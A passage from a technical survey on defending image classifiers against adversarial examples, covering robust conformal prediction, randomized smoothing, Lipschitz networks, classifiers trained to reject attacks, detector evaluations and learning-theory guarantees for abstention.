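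All of these attacks were single-step FGSM attacks. A defender who calibrates on FGSM images and then faces PGD at the same budget has no coverage guarantee, because the two attacks produce different distributions of scores. The last row supports this concern. The network trained at 12/255 appears to do best, with almost one label per set, but its coverage is far worse under the weakest attack than under the strongest. A robust network would handle weak attacks better than strong ones, so this one may instead have learned to recognise the pattern that a strong single-step attack leaves.

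### Raising the threshold to keep the true label

A guarantee against every attack within a budget requires a bound on how much any such attack could change the scores. Gendler and colleagues introduced the method that most later work follows. It uses a score that is low when a label fits well, such as 1 minus the label's softmax output.

1. Calibrate on clean images as usual to get the threshold q̂.
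2. Find a number M such that no change within the budget ε can raise any label's score by more than M.
3. For a new image, which may or may not be attacked, return every label with a score of q̂ + M or less.

Suppose x is the clean image, z is the attacked version and y is a label in the ordinary set for x. Then

score(z, y) ≤ score(x, y) + M ≤ q̂ + M,

so y is also in the enlarged set for z. Every label that passed before the attack still passes after it. The ordinary set for x contains the true label at least 90% of the time, and therefore the enlarged set for z does too.

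For example, let q̂ be 0.5 and M be 0.3. A clean photograph has softmax outputs of 0.60 for "panda" and 0.30 for "bus", and the ordinary set is {panda}. An attack changes the outputs to 0.30 and 0.60, which gives scores of 0.70 and 0.40, so the ordinary method now returns {bus}. The repaired method raises the threshold to 0.8 and returns {panda, bus}.

This method signals doubt by adding labels, which is the opposite of answering an attack with the null set. The enlarged set contains every label in the clean set, so an attack within the budget can never empty a non-empty set. The method also adds labels on clean images, because it can't distinguish them from altered ones. If q̂ + M reaches 1, every image's set contains every label, so the guarantee holds but the sets carry no information.

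Massena and colleagues give a more general form of the rule, which doesn't need the same M for every image. It includes a label if the ordinary set for any image within ε of the new one includes it, so the result is the union of the ordinary sets for all the images the attacker could have started from. Nobody can check all of those images, so the methods bound the change in score instead, and they differ in how they do this.

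### Smoothing with many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing obtains the bound by averaging the label's score over many noisy copies of the image. Each copy has independent bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. If the attacker moves the image by a distance much smaller than σ, the noisy copies of the original and of the attacked image come from almost the same distribution, so the two averages can't differ by much.

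Φ⁻¹ converts an average score into standard deviations of a bell curve. On that scale, the exact limit on how much an attack with L2 budget ε can raise the score is M = ε/σ. Gendler and colleagues found that setting σ to twice the budget worked well, which makes M equal to 0.5. An average score of 0.30 then converts to −0.52, and an attack can raise it to at most −0.02, which is 0.49 on the original scale.

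With networks trained on noisy images, smoothing alone restored most of the lost coverage, bringing it to between 86.8% and 88.1% under an attack designed for smoothed classifiers. Also raising the threshold brought coverage slightly above 90% but made the prediction sets larger.

The bound applies to the true average, though, and a computer can only estimate that from a limited number of copies. Gendler and colleagues used 256 copies for each CIFAR image and 64 for each ImageNet image, without correcting for the error in the estimate. Later methods added the correction, which makes the sets larger unless there are very many copies. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that methods up to 2024 needed about 10,000 copies per image for acceptably small sets. BinCP, a 2025 method by two of the same researchers, reduced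 that to about 200.

The guarantee also covers only attacks within the stated budget. Liu and colleagues tested Gendler and colleagues' method at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is common for CIFAR and four times the original budget. On networks without adversarial training, the sets again included nearly every class. In preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Qian and Xing found that the method lost its coverage under an L∞ attack of 8/255. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such an attack can move an image by up to 1.74 in L2 distance.

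### Networks with a built-in limit

Massena and colleagues avoid the noise by training networks that are 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm, which means their structure guarantees that the output never changes by more than the input does. They compute each label's score from its logit with a smooth curve whose maximum slope is 1/(4T), where T controls the curve's steepness. An attack of size ε can therefore change the score by at most ε/(4T). If ε is 0.02 and T is 0.05, M is 0.1.

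The calculation needs one pass through the network and no random sampling. On ImageNet, at an L2 budget of 0.02 and a target coverage of 90%, the sets averaged 111 labels and took 0.012 seconds per image. The smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.92 seconds. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because it used 1,024 copies per image, about a tenth of what the method needs.

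A budget of 0.02 is also tiny. In an ordinary image file, it lets the attacker change only 26 of the photograph's colour values by one brightness step each. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only L2 changes and that its performance at larger budgets is still an open question. The method also requires a network with a known and fairly tight Lipschitz bound, so it can't be added to most networks already in use.

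### One noisy copy

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep the noise but use a single copy. Instead of bounding each label's score, they bound the coverage of the whole procedure. The classifier adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target. For an L2 budget ε and a final coverage of 90%, the target is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + ε/σ).

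When σ is 0.5, an attack budget of 0.25 requires calibrating for 96.3% coverage, and a budget of 0.5 requires 98.9%. An attack within the budget then cannot lower coverage below 90%. Calibrating for higher coverage enlarges the sets, as raising the threshold does.

The table compares the methods at 90% guaranteed coverage. The set sizes for the single-copy method come from a ResNet with σ = 0.5 on clean CIFAR-10 images.

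| Method | Images | L2 budget | Average labels per set | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2024) | ImageNet | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | ImageNet | 0.02 | 111 | 1 |
| Single noisy copy | ImageNet | 0.06 | 14.0 | 1 |
| Single noisy copy | ImageNet | 0.12 | 18.2 | 1 |
| Single noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Single noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1 |
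| Single noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 5.3 | 1 |
| Single noisy copy | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 10.0 | 1 |

On ImageNet, the single-copy method returned about an eighth as many labels as the Lipschitz method while allowing the attacker three times the budget. The networks differed, so the gap isn't due to the method alone. Smoothing with many copies can still produce smaller sets with enough computing time, but Zargarbashi and colleagues found that one copy did about as well as BinCP with 64 to 128 copies.

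The saving matters most for large networks. One pipeline removes noise with a diffusion model and then classifies with a vision transformer. It took 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet photographs with one copy of each, and 1 hour 11 minutes with 128 copies of each.

The jump to all ten labels at a budget of 0.75 seems to come from the size of the calibration set. That budget requires calibrating for 99.7% coverage, which takes at least 369 held-out images. With fewer, no score is extreme enough to serve as the threshold. The experiment used about 205, so the prediction sets had to include every label to guarantee coverage. More calibration images would probably have produced somewhat smaller sets.

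The single-copy guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. The same photograph can also get quite different sets on different runs. The Lipschitz method has neither problem.

### From guaranteed sets to abstention

Software that acts only when a prediction set contains exactly one label, as in the earlier examples, is a classifier that abstains. It can act wrongly only when the true label is missing from the set. With repaired sets, that happens at most 10% of the time under any attack within the budget, and no detector in the 2017 retest had such a guarantee.

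But the software would rarely act. At the smallest ImageNet budget that Zargarbashi and colleagues report, 0.06, only 13.9% of clean photographs got a set with one label or none. The software would pass at least 86% of ordinary photographs to a person, and its robust accuracy with rejection could not exceed 13.9%. A lower coverage target would produce more single labels but weaken the limit on wrong ones.

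## Classifiers trained to reject attacks, and the cost of rejecting

A classifier may make few mistakes under attack because it rejects many inputs, including ordinary ones. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) combined mistakes under attack and rejections of ordinary inputs into a single loss, and trained a network to minimize it, so the network learned to classify and to reject at the same time.

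### One objective for labelling and rejecting

The quantity is a weighted sum of two error rates:

total error = natural error + λ · adversarial error.

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of images for which the classifier accepts and mislabels at least one version within the perturbation budget. Rejecting an attacked image does not count toward adversarial error. The weight λ sets how much adversarial error matters relative to natural error.

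Laidlaw and Feizi's method, CARL, gives the network an extra output for rejection, much as Grosse and colleagues did, but changes what the network learns from attacked images. On clean images it uses the usual training loss. On an attacked image x′ with true label y, the loss is

−log( p(y|x′) + p(⊥|x′) ),

which is small when the network favours the true label, rejection or a mixture of the two. Suppose an attacked panda gets 5% for "panda", 90% for rejection and 5% for "bus". The usual loss would be 3.0, but this one is 0.05. If "bus" gets the 90% instead, the loss is 2.3. A second version of CARL multiplies −log p(y|x′) by −log p(⊥|x′), with a similar effect.

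Training needs a steady supply of images that the network mislabels and fails to reject. Networks trained against one attack of this kind tended to be weak against another, so Laidlaw and Feizi switched between attacks at random. They then tested each network with six adaptive white-box attacks and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

Laidlaw and Feizi compared CARL with a simpler rule, which Tramèr later used in his converse. The rule takes its labels from an adversarially trained forced-label classifier and rejects every image within a distance γ of a label change. Let F(r) be the share of images that an attacker with budget r could make the forced-label classifier get wrong. They prove that the rule's natural error is F(γ) and its adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ). A larger γ therefore raises the natural error and lowers the bound on the adversarial error.

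The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with the second version of CARL.

| Classifier | Clean, correct | Clean, rejected | Clean, wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rejects | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Rejects within 4/255 of a label change | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Rejects within 8/255 of a label change | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
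| CARL, λ = 1/4 | 76.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 49.3% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

When their adversarial errors were similar, CARL correctly labelled at most about three percentage points more of the clean images than the distance rule did. Its advantage was larger on MNIST, where it had less than half the distance rule's adversarial error at the same natural error. CARL is also much faster, because the distance rule has to run an attack on every image.

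In the third row, caution lowers the rule's accuracy on clean images to 49.7%, about the same as the never-rejecting classifier's accuracy under attack (49.1%), as in the converse. To avoid accepting mistakes, the rule rejects nearly every image that an attacker could have made the classifier get wrong, even when nobody attacks.

The best choice depends on λ. If λ is 1, the total error is 73.8% for the classifier that never rejects and 59.3% for the most cautious CARL network. If attacks are rare and λ is 0.1, the totals are 28.0% and 48.4%, so it is better never to reject.

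The table doesn't show how many images have both kinds of error, so we can't tell from it whether CARL improves robust accuracy with rejection. For CARL with λ = 1/2, that accuracy could be from 37.5% to 64.4%, a range that includes the 49.1% achieved without rejection. The 4/255 rule would score 62.9% if its distance check were exact, by the argument behind Tramèr's converse. But Laidlaw and Feizi estimated the distance with an attack, which can miss a nearby input that the classifier labels differently.

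CARL networks also rejected some kinds of input that were not in their training. Seven of the eight CIFAR-10 networks rejected at least 99.7% of pure noise images. The eighth, which had rejected only 3.7% of clean images, rejected no noise images.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that in two-class problems, a classifier with a reject option can gain robustness only by doing worse on clean inputs. The paper found the same trade-off on MNIST. It leaves open whether adjusting the class boundary and the reject region together, as CARL does, can give a better trade-off than adjusting either alone.

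### A price for each rejection

Laidlaw and Feizi's objective does not penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered picture, however small the change. Chen and colleagues, whose retest found that CCAT rejected digits that had barely changed, instead penalize each rejection according to the size of the change, a setting they call stratified rejection. The penalty is large for a slightly altered picture, which should still be easy to label, and small for a heavily altered one.

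For each picture, the attacker picks the permitted version with the highest cost. An accepted wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs 0, and a rejection costs ℓ(r), where r is the size of the change. The total robust loss is the average of these worst costs over all pictures. Chen and colleagues use two forms of ℓ:

- step: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise
- ramp: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ.

With a budget of 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting a picture after a change of 2/255 counts as 0.56 of an error, and rejecting it after a change of 6/255 counts as 0.06. The step form includes two familiar measures. If α₀ is 0, the only rejections that count as errors are those of clean pictures, and the total robust loss is 100% minus robust accuracy with rejection. If α₀ is 1, every rejection within the budget counts as a full error.

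Their own method, CPR, trains a network against attacks in the usual way and adds a consistency check:

1. Label the image with the network.
2. Search a small region around the image for a version that gets a different label.
3. If the search finds one, reject the image. Otherwise, return the label.

This is Laidlaw and Feizi's distance rule with a much smaller radius. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the radius to 0.0055, or about 1.4 brightness steps, so that the check rejects about 5% of the clean images the network labels correctly. The search adds ten forward and backward passes through the network for each image.

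A small radius can still protect many pictures. Suppose a change of 7/255 is just enough to alter the network's label for a picture. Without rejection, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 succeeds. With the check, the attacker has to get past the boundary and out of the reject region beyond it, which takes at least 8.4/255. But a change of only 5.6/255 gets the picture rejected. Increasing the radius raises the change needed to get a wrong label and lowers the change needed to cause a rejection by the same amount.

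The table shows results on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. The fourth row uses Sheikholeslami and colleagues' trained reject class without its certificates. The two loss columns use a budget of 8/255, and lower losses are better.

| Method | Clean images rejected | Robust accuracy with rejection, 8/255 | Step loss, α₀ = 0.05 | Ramp loss, t = 2 | Robust accuracy with rejection, 16/255 |
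|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 47.6% | 0.524 | 0.524 | 10.8% |
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 13.0% | 50.0% | 0.501 | 0.507 | 10.5% |
| CCAT | 9.1% | 27.7% | 1.000 | 0.984 | 8.8% |
| Trained reject class | 2.1% | 46.7% | 0.533 | 0.533 | 9.5% |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 9.6% | 56.7% | 0.433 | 0.443 | 17.1% |
| TRADES, CPR | 9.6% | 57.1% | 0.429 | 0.438 | 21.9% |

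CPR raised robust accuracy with rejection by about nine points over the same network without rejection. A confidence threshold raised it by about two points, and the trained reject class did slightly worse than plain adversarial training. When attacks could make perturbations twice as large as those used in training, the best method failed on 78% of images.

CCAT's step loss of 1.000 means that, for every test image, either a change of at most 5% of the budget got it rejected or some change within the full budget led to an accepted mistake. Forced rejections were a much smaller problem for CPR on CIFAR-10. If every rejection counted as a full error, its accuracy with ordinary adversarial training would be at most 44.4%, about three points below the 47.6% without rejection. From these figures, the check is worth having under constant attack as long as a forced rejection does less than about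 three quarters of the harm of an accepted mistake.

### Rejection as the attacker's aim

Some attackers try to make a classifier reject so many inputs that it becomes useless, rather than make it give a wrong label. This is a denial-of-service attack. Chen and colleagues built separate attacks for this purpose, and their MNIST results show that a robust classifier can do badly against them.

With TRADES training and an L∞ budget of 0.3, CPR's robust accuracy with rejection was 95.8%. The same network without the rejection check labelled 89.3% of digits correctly under attack, so the check cut accepted mistakes from 10.7% to at most 4.2%. But when an attack aimed to cause rejections, only 0.4% of digits kept the correct label under every change it tried. For about 95% of digits, then, attackers failed to get a wrong label accepted but could get the digit rejected.

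Most of these rejections required large changes, so the step loss barely counted them. The ramp loss with t = 2 did count them, and by that measure CPR did worse than a confidence threshold on the same kind of network (0.130 compared with 0.075).

The classifier in the earlier speckle example is open to the same attack. At 99% coverage, a shift of about 2.1 brightness steps produces the null set, and a shift of about 2.8 produces a wrong label. Tightening the thresholds to 50% coverage raises the shift needed for a wrong label to 4.4 steps but lowers the shift needed for the null set to 0.6. Hechtlinger and colleagues would count all of these null sets as successes, even those the attacker wanted.

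Whether a null set is a safe failure depends on what the system does next. Laidlaw and Feizi give the examples of a diagnosis program that requests further tests and a car that steers around an unknown object, makes a controlled stop or asks a human to take over. In these cases the fallback is more reliable than the classifier, and there is time to use it.

Whether rejection stops an attack also depends on the attacker's purpose. Suppose a door opens when a camera recognises a member of staff and stays shut when the classifier returns the null set. An intruder who causes a null set gains nothing, but someone who wants to keep staff out, perhaps by tampering with the camera, succeeds by causing one.

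Even a good fallback has limited capacity. A hospital might run 2,000 scans a day through a classifier and have enough doctors to review 200 rejected ones. If the classifier rejects 5% of clean scans, the doctors have 100 to review. If an attacker makes it reject another 300, they have 400, and half go unreviewed that day, including some that nobody altered.

Chen and colleagues' penalty for rejecting an input depends only on how much the input was changed. They suggest that future work could also let the penalty depend on the input itself. Rejecting a stop sign, for instance, is probably worse than rejecting a parking sign.

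### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) leaves the original classifier unchanged and trains a second network to check its answers. This verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on images that fool the classifier, mislead the current verifier and produce internal activity typical of the wrong class. It learns to recover the original label from these images while staying close to the classifier's probabilities on clean ones.

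In use, the classifier predicts a class and the verifier assigns that class a probability. The system rejects the image if this probability is below a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images. For example, if the classifier predicts "bus" and the verifier gives "bus" a probability of only 10%, the system rejects the image when the threshold for "bus" is above 10%.

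Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. It rejected between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean images. The attackers knew both networks and the rejection rule, and each attack aimed for a particular wrong label. For comparison, the researchers attacked four other detectors, each with an attack aimed at that detector's score. The table gives the bypass rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector then accepted.

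| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, L∞ 8/255, attack used in training | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L∞ 8/255, two other attacks | 57.1–57.5% | 56.0–56.8% | 51.2–51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Confidence, L∞ 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, L∞ 8/255 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, L∞ 8/255 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
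| Classifier trained on internal activity, L∞ 8/255 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |

The older scores gave almost no protection. Under Mahalanobis distance, the score most relevant to density-based rejection, an attacked CIFAR-10 image looked more normal than a clean one in more than 99% of random pairs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used a simplified version of this distance that ignores how features vary together, so the full version might do somewhat better.

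The verifier stopped a little under half of the L∞ attacks, and did about as well against two attacks that its training had not included. This is encouraging, but all three attacks had the same limit on pixel changes. The verifier let through about 95% of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Part of that drop comes from the size of the L2 budget. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, an L2 budget of 3.0 permits every change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits, and many larger ones. Spread evenly, it shifts each pixel value by almost 14 brightness steps. Full-size STL-10 photographs have 96 by 96 pixels, so the same budget spread evenly shifts each value by fewer than five steps. That may be why the L2 attack did worse than the L∞ attacks on STL-10.

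Training against adaptive attacks produced nearly all of the benefit. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training in a CIFAR-10 test, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The "signature" part of the method, which makes training images resemble the wrong class internally, helped the verifier label clean images but made it worse at detecting attacks. Removing it lowered the bypass rate under the L∞ attack from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10.

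### What the bypass rate counts

Bypass rates exclude every image on which the attack failed to fool the classifier. Each test used 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and gave the attacker's chosen label after the attack. Readers can therefore infer little about the whole system from a detector's bypass rate unless they also know how often the attack fools the classifier.

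Suppose an attacker tries 100 images on each of two systems. The first has a fragile classifier that mislabels 98 of them, and its detector accepts 57% of those, or about 56 images. The second has a robust classifier that mislabels 50, and its detector accepts 80% of those, or 40 images. The second system accepts fewer mislabeled images, although its bypass rate is much higher.

Attacks on the classifier in the verifier tests produced the chosen wrong label at least 96.4% of the time, so on CIFAR-10 at least 55% of correctly labelled images ended as accepted mistakes under the L∞ attack. Since the classifier labelled 93.0% of clean images correctly, robust accuracy with rejection can be at most about 42%. Subtracting clean rejections would lower this figure, and it would fall further if the attacker could try all nine wrong labels on each image.

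At the same budget, Chen and colleagues measured 47.6% for adversarial training with no rejection and 56.7% with CPR. The networks and attacks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that the verifier makes the whole system more robust than ordinary adversarial training does. The system with the verifier does better on clean images, correctly labeling and accepting at least 87% of them, compared with about 81% for CPR.

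The tests also don't cover attackers who try to cause rejections. Such an attacker would only need to lower the verifier's support for a correct answer, without fooling the classifier.

### Other detectors of 2026

Researchers have also tested several other recent detectors against attacks designed to evade them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use a vision-language model to score how well each picture matches 70 general descriptions, then train a small network to spot unusual patterns in the scores. On CIFAR-10, the detector ranked a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one at least 98.9% of the time under three static attacks. The figure fell to between 76.9% and 82.4% under detector-aware versions of those attacks.

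Those adaptive attacks may have been weak. Mahalanobis distance still ranked images correctly 74.1% of the time under one of them, but only 0.6% of the time under a direct attack with a slightly smaller budget in the verifier tests. The underlying networks differ, which could explain some of the gap, but a stronger attack might also lower the new detector's figures.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of images, as Grosse and colleagues did. They measure how widely a batch's features spread and how much they move when random noise is added, and set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean batches. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the test caught every batch of ten images altered by a static attack. Against an adaptive attack, it caught 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of twenty.

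An attacker can also avoid detection by mixing attacked images with clean ones. In a static test with 50 images per batch, USAD caught 90.0% of batches containing 20 attacked images, but only 35.0% of those containing 10. The method also doesn't identify which images in a batch to reject, and a harmless change in the kind of images it receives can trigger it.

A detector based on one network's internal activity usually stops working when its owner replaces that network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts the old detector to the new network. Across four detector-aware attacks, this worked better overall than training a new detector from scratch, though not always when little data was available.

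By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports only static tests. Its detector, SAEgis, breaks a vision-language model's internal activity into thousands of features and counts how many attack-related features are active. When it combined three layers of the model, it caught an average of 97.0% of attacked images from familiar collections and 96.2% from unfamiliar ones. None of the attacks was designed to keep the attack-related features inactive.

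Even without such an attacker, the detector's false alarm rate was hard to control. The researchers set its threshold to flag 2% of clean images. When they chose the features and threshold on medical images and tested the detector on ordinary photographs, its precision fell as low as 81.9%. The detector caught every attacked image in that test, so this precision means it also flagged about 22 of the 100 clean photographs.

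## Learning guarantees that rely on abstention

The evidence for most of the detectors so far comes from tests, and stronger attacks have usually made the results worse. Learning theory offers proofs instead, and in some settings they show that classifiers that can abstain have guarantees that no classifier forced to label every input can match. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved such a result in *Beyond Perturbations* for an attacker who can replace the test inputs with anything.

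### Test inputs that an attacker chooses freely

The learner trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples from some source. The same source then produces n clean test inputs. An attacker who knows the training data, h, the true labelling rule and the learner's algorithm can change any number of these inputs. The learner receives the whole altered test set, without labels, before deciding which inputs to reject.

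The learner has to keep two rates low. The error rate is the share of the altered test set that the learner accepts and mislabels. The clean rejection rate is the share of the original test inputs that fall in the reject region, including originals that the attacker replaced. Rejecting an altered input does not in itself raise either rate.

A learner that must label every input can't guarantee a low error rate when an attacker chooses the test examples. If all the training examples are copies of one picture, they contain no information about other pictures, and the attacker can fill the test set with those. Even a good classifier makes some mistakes, and an attacker who finds an input it mislabels can fill the test set with copies of that input.

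That trick also defeats a classifier that can abstain but fixes its reject region in advance, because the attacker only has to find one misclassified input that the classifier accepts, then repeat it. A learner that sees the test set before deciding what to reject can notice thousands of near copies of one input, even if each looks normal on its own.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, and the true label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. If some training examples have the label 1, the learner can reject the gaps between the outermost 1s and the nearest 0s, and make no errors. If all the training examples have the label 0, the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner can then reject every gap that contains more than k test inputs and answer 0 elsewhere. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors.

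### Rejecting where plausible rules disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to any family of rules that assign one of two labels. It assumes that the true rule belongs to the family and that every training label is correct.

1. Choose a rule h from the family that fits all the training labels.
2. Among the other rules that fit all the training labels, find the one that disagrees with h on the most accepted test inputs.
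3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The error rate can't exceed ε when the algorithm stops, because the true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the algorithm would continue.

The clean rejection rate stays low because every rule the algorithm picks agrees with h on the training examples, so the reject region contains none of them. Clean test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so a region that contained many clean test inputs would almost certainly contain some training examples too.

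This last step fails if the family is so flexible that it can draw a region around the clean test inputs and still avoid every training example. The VC dimension, d, measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs to which the family's rules can give every possible combination of labels. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can label three points in a row 1, 0, 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most

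ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ),

whatever test set the attacker chooses. For intervals, with 10,000 training examples and δ = 1%, ε* is 7.6%. With a million examples it is 0.9%. The learner can also exchange one kind of failure for the other. With 10,000 examples, lowering the limit on errors to 2% raises the limit on clean rejections to 28.6%.

The limit here shrinks only in proportion to √(d/n), whereas the error of ordinary learning without an attacker shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. For some families, no algorithm can improve on √(d/n). Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. If even the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of the data, no learner can guarantee that both rates stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5% when η is 1%.

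The bound limits how many attacks succeed but does not prevent them all. An error rate of 7.6% on 10,000 test inputs allows about 760 accepted mistakes, so the bound offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a simplified version, URejectron, on handwritten letters. It trains a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, and rejects inputs that clearly belong to the test set. For each of eight letters, the attacker found one misclassified example and submitted 3,000 near copies, mixed with an equal number of ordinary letters. At a suitable threshold, URejectron made few errors and rejected few of the ordinary letters.

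SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain without seeing the test set, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters but a reported 76.78% in this test. The second figure shows that SelectiveNet accepted many of the copies, though it can't be a share of the whole test set, because half of that set was ordinary letters. The test suits URejectron because thousands of near copies are easy to spot in a batch.

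### One input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that must respond to each input before the next one arrives. In each of T rounds, an attacker either lets an ordinary input through or injects one of their own. The learner answers 0, 1 or ⊥ (abstain) and then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker injected. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

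Suppose the true label is 1 for every number above some hidden threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 for the rest. After a few rounds, the examples seen so far show that the threshold lies between the largest number labeled 0 and the smallest number labeled 1. An attacker can keep injecting numbers from this gap, and a learner that must label every number will get a fixed share of them wrong for as long as the attack continues.

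A learner that abstains inside the gap never mislabels an input, and it makes few wrongful abstentions. Among any n ordinary inputs, only the two nearest the threshold, one on each side, could fall inside the gap left by the others. The chance that the newest input is one of these two is at most 2/n, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions over a million rounds is at most about 28. Injected inputs can't raise this bound, because their labels are correct and can only narrow the gap.

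Abstaining whenever there is any doubt is too cautious for more complicated families, so Goel and colleagues also give a method that sometimes predicts despite doubt. It assumes the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. For each possible label, the learner calculates how much flexibility the remaining rules would have if that label were correct. If both labels would leave nearly as much flexibility as before, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake eliminates a large part of the flexibility. The number of mistakes grows only with d² log T, and the number of wrongful abstentions only with d, however many inputs the attacker injects.

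*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected some inaccuracies in the proofs and extended the approach to random label errors, but only for thresholds.

### The price of not knowing the ordinary data

Two papers from February 2026 show how much that method depends on knowing the distribution. In one, *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) prove that without this knowledge, the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions must grow at least as fast as √T for some families of VC dimension 1.

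Their example is a tree in which every node has many branches. The true rule assigns the label 1 to the nodes along one path from the root and 0 to all other nodes. If there are 10,000 rounds, the attacker divides them into about 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the learner sees only the branches below one node of the path, and one of those branches continues the path. The inputs in one randomly chosen block are ordinary, and the attacker injects the inputs in all the other blocks.

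The learner can't tell which block is the ordinary one, so each abstention has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrongful. Answering 0 instead risks missing the branch that continues the path, which adds at least about 0.004 mistakes per round on average. Either way, the expected total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions over 10,000 rounds is at least about 37, and what the learner finds out in one block doesn't help in the next.

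Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give the full trade-off. For some family of VC dimension 1, whatever the learner, the number of rounds T and the number α between 0 and 1, there is an attacker who causes, on average,

at least T^α/32 mistakes, or at least T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions.

The table gives both limits for a million rounds.

| α | Mistakes | Or wrongful abstentions |
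|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 15,811 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 988 | 16 |

A learner that averages less than 0.99 mistakes against every attacker must therefore make nearly 16,000 wrongful abstentions against at least one of them. The attackers in this proof choose all their injections in advance, so the limits hold even when attackers don't react to the learner's answers. These limits don't apply to the threshold learner because its family is easier.

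An algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within a logarithmic factor of these limits for families of VC dimension 1. At α = 0.5, it makes at most 2,000 mistakes and about 13,800 wrongful abstentions in a million rounds.

More complicated families are harder. Yu and Blanchard give an algorithm for any family with a finite VC dimension. Both kinds of failure grow roughly as T^(3/4), but this guarantee holds only against attackers who choose their injections in advance. Yu and Blanchard prove similar results against attackers who adapt, but for families with extra structure, such as rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary. Edelman and Goel lower the growth for such rules to about T^(2/3) in two dimensions. It is still unknown whether a comparable guarantee is possible for every family against adaptive attackers.

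### People who game a classifier

Abstention can also help against people who misrepresent themselves to get a favourable decision, such as job applicants who embellish their CVs. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, prove that a decision-maker who chooses the abstention rule optimally is never worse off than one who can't abstain, because never abstaining is one of the available rules.

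Their one-dimensional example shows how large the gain can be. People's true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2, and people whose true score is above 0 are qualified. Anyone can raise their reported score, but raising it by more than 1 isn't worth it, even to be accepted. The decision-maker's loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for an abstention.

Without abstention, everyone with a true score between −1 and 0 reports 0 and gets accepted, so the average loss is 0.25. The best rule abstains on reported scores between −1 and 1. Qualified people with true scores below 1 then raise their reported scores to 1, which isn't worthwhile for unqualified people. The rule ends up abstaining only on people with true scores between −1 and 0, and the average loss falls to 0.05.

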